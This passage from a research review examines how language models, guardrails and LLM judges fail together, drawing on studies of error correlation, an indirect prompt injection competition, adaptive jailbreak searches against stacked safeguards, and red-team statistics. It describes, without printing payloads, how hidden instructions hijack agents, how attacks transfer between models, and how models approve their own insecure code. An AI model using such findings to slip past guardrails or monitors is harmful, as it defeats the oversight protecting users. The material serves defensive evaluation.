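A company that uses one model to check another may choose a checker from a different family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They used a probe to read from each model's internal states whether it judged a claim to be true, then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim.

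With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only a little lower across families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

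This can happen because the formula for φ implies that the joint failure rate is the overlap expected by chance plus the overlap added by correlation. A lower correlation reduces only the second part. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time by chance, and the correlation adds 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%. If the company replaces the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, and the correlation drops to 0.26, the total falls to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the total is 9.5%, so most of the benefit is lost.

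In the experiment, two of the five families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families:

| Share of false claims that both models accept | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| First probe: expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
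| First probe: added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| First probe: total | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second probe: expected by chance | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Second probe: added by correlation | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Second probe: total | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Even the one-point improvement with the first probe was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size. Joint failure rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by measuring that rate for the two models it plans to use than by checking that they come from different families.

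This result may not hold for models that rarely fail. If two models each fail on 1% of prompts, both would fail on only 0.01% if their failures were independent, so almost all of their joint failures come from the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut the joint failure rate by about 27%, from 0.37% to 0.27%. Using a model from a different family could therefore help more when both models rarely fail, if it lowers the correlation as much as it did here.

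### Predicting which pairs will differ

Since family names are a weak guide, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one in how models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of two responses joined together, the distance between them is

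(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two responses each compress to 100 bytes and the joined text compresses to 130, the distance is 0.3, so the responses share many patterns. If the joined text needs 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. Responses can also look similar just because they have the same length or use the same characters. To account for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the scrambled text. They call what remains generative-process diversity, because they take it to reflect how differently two models produce text.

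Pairs of models with more of this diversity gave the same wrong answer less often on ten other benchmarks. The relationship was weak but negative on all ten, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. Adjusting with a stronger measure of similarity in meaning shrank the correlation to −0.106. A version of the diversity measure that removes each model's individual tendencies gave somewhat stronger results. Similarity in meaning was not a useful predictor by itself.

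Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models that answered by majority vote. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. They also had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong. The gains were modest, but choosing the groups required only samples of the models' writing, not an answer key. Nobody has yet shown that the measure also predicts shared jailbreaks.

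Some pairs of models seem to have almost unrelated errors. On Helm, 2.5% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues examined agreed on wrong answers no more often than chance. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's reference answer. Across the questions, Claude's and Gemini's deviations from the reference had a correlation of only 0.12, while every pair among the other eight models had a correlation of at least 0.85.

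This is weaker evidence of independent failure than it looks. With only 62 questions, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. The ratings also measure how closely an answer resembles a single reference answer, and a good answer can differ from it. Eight leading models, including ChatGPT, averaged less than 2 out of 5, which probably overstates how often they were wrong. Still, the results are a reminder that a high average correlation can hide pairs of models that behave quite differently.

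### From wrong answers to safety failures

Kim, Goel, Chen, Gorbett, Tieman and their co-authors all studied wrong answers or false judgements, not harmful behaviour. Some of the same overlap is likely in safety failures, because developers train on much of the same public text and some prompts are probably difficult for any model.

But a mathematics problem can be too hard for every existing model, whereas any model that can write a response can also refuse. Whether it does depends heavily on its safety training, which varies between developers. So we can't use the 5.2% all-fail rate in mathematics to estimate how many harmful requests would get past all 67 models. Nor can we assume that safety failures will converge as models become more capable.

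Attackers also choose their prompts. Two models may rarely fail together on a fixed set of questions, but an attacker can search for the few prompts that break both. Studies of wrong answers therefore support expecting some positive correlation between families, but they don't measure how large it is for jailbreaks. Measuring that requires finding attacks on one model and trying them on others.

### A competition to hijack AI agents

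The largest experiment of this kind came from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models, all released by late 2025. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as an email, web page or code file. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. The main results leave out four pilot scenarios.

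Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including rough drafts that participants later improved, so they understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. At least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

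More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between the attack success rate and the score on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

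### Replaying the attacks on other models

After the competition, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on every model that could handle the scenario, and also tested two models that had not taken part. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

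These totals include attacks replayed on the model they came from, so they don't measure transfer alone. Opus failed on about 67 of the 2,679 attacks. The 44 attacks that came from Opus worked on it again at least half the time, so they account for at least 22 of those failures. Attacks from the other models therefore worked on Opus at most 1.7% of the time.

Results by source give a clearer picture:

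| Model on which participants found the attacks | Attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69%, including more than 10% on Opus |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model worked widely on other developers' models, while attacks that broke Qwen rarely or never worked on the two strongest Claude models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, points out the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that breaking a robust model requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow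 instructions, whereas simpler tricks work on vulnerable ones.

Part of this pattern follows from the failure rates alone. On a shared set of attacks, the share of attacks that transfer from model A to model B is the rate at which both models fail divided by the rate at which A fails. Suppose a robust model fails on 0.5% of attacks, a vulnerable one fails on 8.5%, and both fail on 0.3%. Then 60% of the attacks that break the robust model also break the vulnerable one, but only 3.5% transfer in the other direction. Both transfer rates are about seven times what they would be if the models failed independently. So few attacks can transfer to a robust model even when its failures are strongly correlated with the other model's.

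The same arithmetic doesn't fully explain the Qwen result. At least 44% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus also worked on Qwen, and no model in the competition had a failure rate above 8.5%. If participants had tried the same attacks on both models, at least 2.6% of the 276 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, or about seven, should have worked on Opus. The actual share rounds to zero, probably because participants chose different attacks for different models, and those attacking Qwen could stop as soon as they found one that worked.

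Testing a new model by replaying old attacks can miss its weaknesses. The attacks on Qwen would have made Opus look immune, but participants who targeted Opus directly broke it in about a third of the scenarios.

Gray Swan also released 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models (those whose weights are not public). The organisers chose these 95 for release because they had not transferred, so the set doesn't show that attacks on Qwen never work on closed models.

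### How much the replays can show

Participants were free to choose which models and scenarios to attack, so the effort was uneven. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Differences in attention probably don't explain the ranking, because the interface hid the models' names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher failure rates. But a few skilled people may have strongly influenced which weaknesses came to light.

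Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which makes transfer look more common than it would be among independently found attacks. The most successful template appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. This shows that one idea can work against many developers' models, but the 63 successes are not independent discoveries of a shared weakness.

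Each replay was a single run, and an attack often failed when replayed even on the model where a participant had found it. It is therefore fairer to compare transfer rates with the success rate of replays on the original model than with 100%. By that standard, the 44–81% for attacks from Opus is very high. The competition also left out external filters, and most models had their extended reasoning switched off, so the results concern the models themselves, not the products that companies build around them.

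### Transfer within a developer's family

The competition provides only weak evidence that models from the same developer share more weaknesses. Anthropic makes both Sonnet and Opus, and Sonnet was the only other model for which successful attacks also worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also one of the most robust models, and attacks that broke robust models generally transferred better. Attacks that broke Claude Haiku 4.5, the third Anthropic model in the competition, worked on Opus no more than 10% of the time.

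Studies that generate attacks automatically suggest a larger family effect. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), attacks developed against a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights succeeded 88% of the time on that model and 64% on the 72-billion version. They succeeded 43% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 45% on Llama 3.1 8B, which belong to other families. However, the larger Qwen model may be easier to attack than those two. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to attack the same model with prompts developed against models inside and outside its family. Chang and colleagues could make such comparisons because they trained their own models, but all of those models had the same architecture.

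Attacks developed on Qwen can also work on Claude. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks tuned on a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time, compared with 1% for the Qwen attacks in the competition. The two experiments used different Qwen models, kinds of attack and definitions of success. The transfer rate between two families probably depends on which attacks are used, and an attacker who knows the target will not choose them at random.

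## Do layered guardrails fail together?

Companies stack guardrails in the hope that their miss rates multiply. If their misses are independent, three guardrails that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%, but the misses may be correlated.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, worry that alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing AI systems so that they don't cause harm, could also fail together. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

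They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Three of the cheapest techniques were training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and letting a weaker system supervise a stronger one. By their analysis, the same five conditions threaten all three. Two other techniques, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal states, clearly have only one such condition in common.

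Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail at different times. Guardrails are easier to study because a tester can give several of them the same inputs and count the misses.

### Rules and model judges

Yang tested five guardrails on 1,119 written examples of actions an AI agent might propose, such as a command that deletes a database. The correct response to 560 of them was to block the action. One guardrail was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

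| Guardrails | Each misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates how much gets past the two judges by a factor of almost five, but it works well for the rules and a judge. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers (the number of unrelated layers that would let as much through), while the rules and any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.65.

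Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with another judge was equivalent to about 1.3 layers, while pairing it with the rules was equivalent to 1.8. The rules don't use a language model, which may be why they miss different actions from the judges, but these data can't show whether the judges share a flaw or the actions are simply difficult for them.

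The evidence doesn't show that a set of rules solves the problem, because the developers had tuned the rules on one of the collections and added more after failures on another. On the third collection, which covers cloud systems and similar infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. A guardrail that misses half of all attacks will let through about half of the attacks that a second guardrail misses, even if their errors are unrelated.

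Yang also tried 558 risky command-line scripts that another team had collected. Every guardrail missed more than half of them, and the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Even in the main data, where Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, he did not establish independence. The rules and a judge shared so few misses that most of the confidence intervals were too wide for the test he had planned.

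The main limitation is that nobody was trying to get past these guardrails. People or language models wrote the actions in advance, without adapting them to the rules or the judges. An attacker who knows the rules can look for a dangerous action that matches none of them, so a company can't use a value near two layers to predict how well the pair would stop a determined attacker.

### Referrals and substituted models

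GPT-5.5, the judge that often referred actions to a human, did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It caught 21 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges missed if referrals count as catches, and 13 if only blocks count. Yang lists five results that changed substantially in GPT-5.5's favour when referrals counted as catches. The right scoring rule depends on whether the company has people to review the referrals. The gap between judge pairs and rule pairs appeared under both scoring rules, but it was less clear-cut when referrals counted.

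Another problem was that an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions for which Yang had requested Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that named the model. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections partly meant comparing the two models. Yang had planned to use only the majority version in the main analysis, but that would have discarded half of the dangerous actions.

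The substitution doesn't seem to explain the main result. The rules' misses were almost uncorrelated with either version's. Yang also repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude judges. Their individual miss rates changed considerably: Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But judge pairs were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and rule pairs 1.9 to 2.2.

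### Panels of judges

Studies of judges that vote on answers also find that the judges make many of the same errors. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

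All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth about two independent votes, compared with four to six for panels of ten human annotators.

Two judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family slightly lowered the panel's effective number of votes, to 1.9, probably because the best judges make their remaining errors on the same difficult questions.

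*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check labels for online shopping products, reports a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation among 13 judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across datasets. At those levels, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent ones.

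None of these panels judged attacks. People also disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so some of the "errors" are defensible answers. On questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, which is better but still far from nine.

### When the attacker adapts

An attacker can rewrite a prompt to suit each guardrail, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ask three separate questions:

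1. Same request, separate attacks. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both guardrails, using a different prompt for each?
2. Same prompt. Does one prompt get past both guardrails?
3. Whole stack. How often does an attacker succeed against all the guardrails working together?

They tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models, Vicuna 7B, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama 2 7B chat, which refuses much more. Two were text filters, one for improbable wording and one for unusual tokens. Two were probes on an early and a middle layer of the protected model. The others were a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and perturbation aggregation, which runs several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse.

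An automated search then tried three times to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. With no safeguard, it succeeded on 74% of the requests to Vicuna. The guard model cut this to 3% and perturbation aggregation to 65%. The other five each left the rate between 72% and 75%, so they had no detectable effect.

Excluding pairs with the guard model, the correlation between two safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for separate attacks on the same requests. No pair clearly exceeded the repeat-attack baseline of 0.620, since the largest excess was 0.026 and the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used human labels for the responses a person had checked, no pair exceeded the baseline.

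The difficulty of the requests explains 71% of the correlation on Vicuna, so the correlation seems to come mainly from the requests and the protected model. In ten of the fifteen pairs, neither safeguard had a detectable effect by itself, so those comparisons were close to repeated attacks on the model with no safeguards.

The researchers tested whether single prompts got past several safeguards by giving every safeguard the 800 final prompts from all the searches. On Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786 of them. The text filters and probes each blocked between 0 and 30, so they failed together mostly because they blocked so few prompts.

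A safeguard can block many prompts and still prevent few successful attacks. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but attacks succeeded almost as often as with no safeguard, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### Attacking the whole stack

Finally, the researchers ran the search against several safeguards at once. The table gives the results for Vicuna. The second column is the estimate a company could make by testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed.

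| Safeguards | Estimate from separate tests | Success against the strongest one alone | Success against all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |

Multiplying the six success rates without the guard model gives a predicted rate of about 14%, but the actual rate was 57%. The prediction is too low partly because each rate reflects the protected model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times.

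The estimate from separate tests was closer but still too low in every case with enough successes to tell. On Llama 2, the six-safeguard stack failed on 6.3% of requests, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, because some change the prompt or response that others then check.

For the pairs in the table, randomness in the search could explain the gap even if the safeguards don't interact. If two attacks on the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%, which is close to the estimates for the two filters and the two probes. But an attacker facing a stack needs to succeed in only one search, and one search succeeds about 74% of the time. Separate tests therefore make safeguards appear to add protection even when they add none.

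### A second kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a different automated search, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts per request. This second search succeeded less often against the bare Vicuna model (22% instead of 74%) but more often against the guard model (19% instead of 3%). In 55 of the 300 attempts, only the second search got past the guard, and in six only the first did.

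The guard cut the first search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the second's only from 22% to 19%, a drop small enough to be chance. The smaller number of tries can't explain why the second search did better against the guard. A red team that used only the first search would have concluded that the guard stopped nearly every attack.

Comparing the safeguards gave the same result with both searches. The second search had a repeat-attack baseline of 0.296, and only one of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. The testers' choice of attack therefore affected the guard's measured strength much more than it affected whether any two safeguards seemed to share a flaw.

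### Changing the protected model

Block rates show which safeguards depend on the model behind them:

| Safeguard | Prompts from the first search: Vicuna | Prompts from the first search: Llama 2 | Plain harmful requests: Vicuna | Plain harmful requests: Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 96% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Each text filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 49% | 89% | 94% |
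| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% | 44% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the rates are identical because the guard model and the filters inspect the prompt without using the protected model, so they classify the same text the same way whichever model they protect. Probes depend on the protected model, so the researchers had to train new ones for Llama 2, and the probes' results changed.

The guard model is the only strong example of this in the table, since two filters that block nothing will match on any model. The researchers say the filter for improbable wording also uses the protected model's own word probabilities, so it isn't completely independent of the model.

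Even a filter that reads only the prompt can have a different block rate on another model, because attackers may use different prompts. In a test on 800 collected attack prompts, the filter for unusual tokens blocked 7 of those found on Vicuna and 295 of those found on Llama 2. A company that reuses a filter's block rate for a new model is assuming that attackers will send that model similar prompts.

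The middle-layer probe's improvement on Llama 2 also reflects the attack more than the probe. The requests it blocked were those for which the search had found no prompt that passed the probe. But the search performed poorly on Llama 2 in general, and even without any safeguard it had succeeded on only one of these requests.

Other safeguards can lose effectiveness when the protected model changes. On the same prompts, perturbation aggregation cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama 2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. *SoK* reports a similar contrast on larger models. Guardrails that rely on the protected model's internal states were weaker on Vicuna 13B than on Llama 3, while GuardReasoner, a separate guard model, was effective on both.

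### Guards and graders from the protected model's family

Many guard models are fine-tuned chat models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists four guard models, including ones built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma. A company that protects a Llama model with a Llama-based guard might reasonably worry that a prompt that gets past one will also get past the other.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a plausible argument that layered guardrails could fail together. If a model that writes software and a model that checks it learned from the same data, the kinds of mistake the writer tends to make may look normal to the checker. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 would mean that the checker is worse at catching the writer's mistakes than others. Ghanem presents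 the full claim, that models for building, defending and testing software fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

There is little direct evidence about guard models. Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna with a guard that has 8 billion weights, which they credit to Inan and colleagues, the creators of Meta's Llama Guard. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so it and the guard probably belong to the same broad family, although not to the same pretraining run. Of the 800 prompts, 14 got past the guard, and the reported rates imply that 11 of those produced a harmful response. Without a guard, Vicuna failed on 73.5% of all 800 prompts, so we would expect it to fail on about ten of the 14 if the guard's misses were unrelated to Vicuna's weaknesses.

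This gives no sign of a shared blind spot, but 14 prompts are far too few to rule one out. The guard checked responses as well as prompts, which could hide an overlap. Above all, the experiment had no guard from another family for comparison. None of these studies changed the guard's family while keeping the protected model and the attacks the same.

Tests of models that check their own actions provide better evidence, though about a more extreme case. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. The models rated actions they had just produced in the same conversation and, for comparison, the same actions shown in a user's message in a new conversation.

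Models often judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. In one coding test, a model's ratings of its code in a new conversation scored 0.99 for telling working code from faulty code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response that produced it. In another test, models wrote insecure code after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files, and they were five times as likely to approve that code in the original conversation as in a new one.

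The leniency mostly disappeared when another model had written the code, even if the conversation presented it as the rater's own. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code also made little difference. So in these tests, a checker was much more lenient only when it judged its own work in the conversation where it had produced it, and having the same weights as the author was not enough by itself.

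A company could avoid this particular bias by running the check in a new conversation, but errors that the model makes in every conversation would remain. Khullar and colleagues also cite work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found that models favour responses from related models. This could affect a grader that compares families. But favouring a related model's writing is different from missing its harmful responses, and a grader could do either without the other.

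### What a second layer still adds

It would be wrong to conclude that correlated guardrails are useless. A second guardrail helps whenever it blocks an attack that the first would have let through. The reduction in the joint miss rate is

first guardrail's miss rate × share of those misses that the second catches.

In Yang's data, Claude Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Claude Haiku caught 30 of them, about half, even though the two judges' errors were strongly correlated. The rules caught 52. A company that expected the second judge to catch about 90% of what the first missed would overestimate its protection, but it would still be safer than with one judge.

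The benefit of adding a guardrail depends on which ones are already in place. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by that group a new layer would block. The rules blocked between 17 and 28, depending on the group, and the fourth judge blocked between 0 and 13. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, none of the four pairs of guardrails they attacked together did better than its stronger member alone.

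Extra guardrails also block harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests with no safeguard and 26 with the guard model. With all seven safeguards, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard was tested alone. In a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398 with all seven safeguards.

Correlated guardrails can refuse fewer harmless requests in total, because their refusals overlap. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, compared with about 81 if their refusals had been unrelated. Interactions between the safeguards cancelled this advantage when they were combined. The attack success rate was 3.0% with the guard model alone and 2.3% with the full stack, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but the full stack refused more than three times as many harmless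 requests.

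## How far can a single-family number mislead?

A red team that gives one model 100 attack prompts and runs each of them 20 times collects 2,000 responses. Responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so they contain less information than 2,000 independent tests would. Statisticians measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For passes and failures it is

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)),

where θ is the per-prompt failure probability and μ is its average. This is the same number as φ for two runs of one model on the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same θ, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

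With m runs per prompt, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than it would be for independent tests by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. Suppose ρ is 0.6. With 20 runs per prompt, the design effect is then 12.4, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 161 independent tests. If 5% of the responses fail, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. A tester who treated every response as independent would calculate only 0.5 points.

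More runs on the same prompts would hardly help. At this ρ, 100 prompts are equivalent to at most 167 independent tests, however often the tester repeats them. Running 200 prompts ten times each takes the same 2,000 runs as running 100 prompts 20 times each, but is equivalent to about 313 independent tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

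The right value of ρ depends on the model and the prompts. The long test by Broadwater and Broadwater implies that ρ was at least 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 7B and at least 0.12 for Gemma 3n E4B, and the true values could be a good deal higher. The average score doesn't reveal ρ. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models' results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the results were less consistent for each question and varied less between questions.

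The analysis above applies to a claim about prompts like the ones tested. If the claim covers only those 100 prompts, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs of the same prompt. The 2,000 responses then give as much precision as 2,000 / (1 − ρ), or 5,000, independent tests, and the simple error bar is too wide. Ignoring the correlation can therefore make the error bar too narrow or too wide, depending on what the tester claims.

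### Prompts that resemble each other

Prompts are also correlated when a red team puts many harmful requests into the same few jailbreak templates. Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the simple one, and on RACE-H it was only 10% larger.

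Red teams don't always know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On tests of resistance to attack, their correction made performance estimates 4% to 73% more accurate.

Their method is a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation at each level of the data (runs within prompts, and prompts within groups) instead of assuming there is none. Official evaluators have started to recommend such models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST publication behind the example above, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted one to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. For the wider population of questions, it gave narrower error bars than averaging did, but it required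 more assumptions. Britain's AI Security Institute has released free software for fitting these models, described in its paper *HiBayES*. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that ignoring these levels can produce false differences between models. Resampling whole groups of questions, a common alternative, gave estimates that shifted with the amount of data.

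This work is mostly about ordinary benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers neither red-teaming nor the interpretation of results. Red teams can use the same formulas, but these assume that the prompts are a random sample from some larger set, and attack prompts rarely are.

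### When nothing fails

Correlation matters most when a test finds no failures at all. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a test would come out clean only 5% of the time. For n independent tests it is close to 3/n. (A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% in that tail, so its upper end is a little higher.)

| Assumption about the 2,000 clean responses | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound |
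|---|---|---|
| All independent (ρ = 0) | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Assumed ρ of 0.6 | 161 | 1.9% |
| Each run repeats the first (ρ = 1) | 100 | 3.0% |

A company that reported 0.15% when the second assumption was true would understate the upper bound by a factor of twelve. The 1.9% is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. If a few prompts fail about 60% of the time and the rest never do, an exact calculation gives 1.8%. If θ follows a beta distribution with the same ρ, so that many prompts have a small chance of failing, the bound is about 1.0%. The bound cannot exceed 3% for any pattern of failures, as long as the 100 prompts are independent of each other. If they came from ten templates, and every prompt from a template gave the same result, there would be only ten independent tests and the bound would be 26%.

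The tester also can't calculate ρ from results with no failures, because ρ is the variation between prompts divided by the total variation, and both are zero. The tester can borrow a value from an earlier test that did produce failures, but ρ may be different for a safer model. Counting prompts and ignoring the repeats is more cautious, and gives 3%.

A Bayesian analysis still has this problem because it needs a prior, an assumption about θ before the test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt its own independent prior and updates it after each run. If the prior treats all values of θ as equally likely, the estimate of θ for each prompt after 20 clean runs is 1/22, or 4.5%. Averaging over 100 prompts gives the same estimate, with an uncertainty of only about 0.4 points, although the model never failed. A hierarchical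 model would do better by using the results from all the prompts to estimate how common failures are, but when there are no failures, its estimate also depends heavily on its prior.

Kher and colleagues also tried to save runs by always running the prompt whose next result would reduce the uncertainty most. On two tests of AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading runs evenly across prompts. On 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini it offered little advantage, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. For a red team whose target nearly always refuses, new prompts are therefore a better use of money than carefully allocated repeats.

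### A thousand copies and one input

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that fails on 1% of inputs on average, and all of them receive the same randomly drawn input, such as an email sent to every customer. The expected number of failures is 10, whatever the correlation. The variance of the number of failures among N copies is

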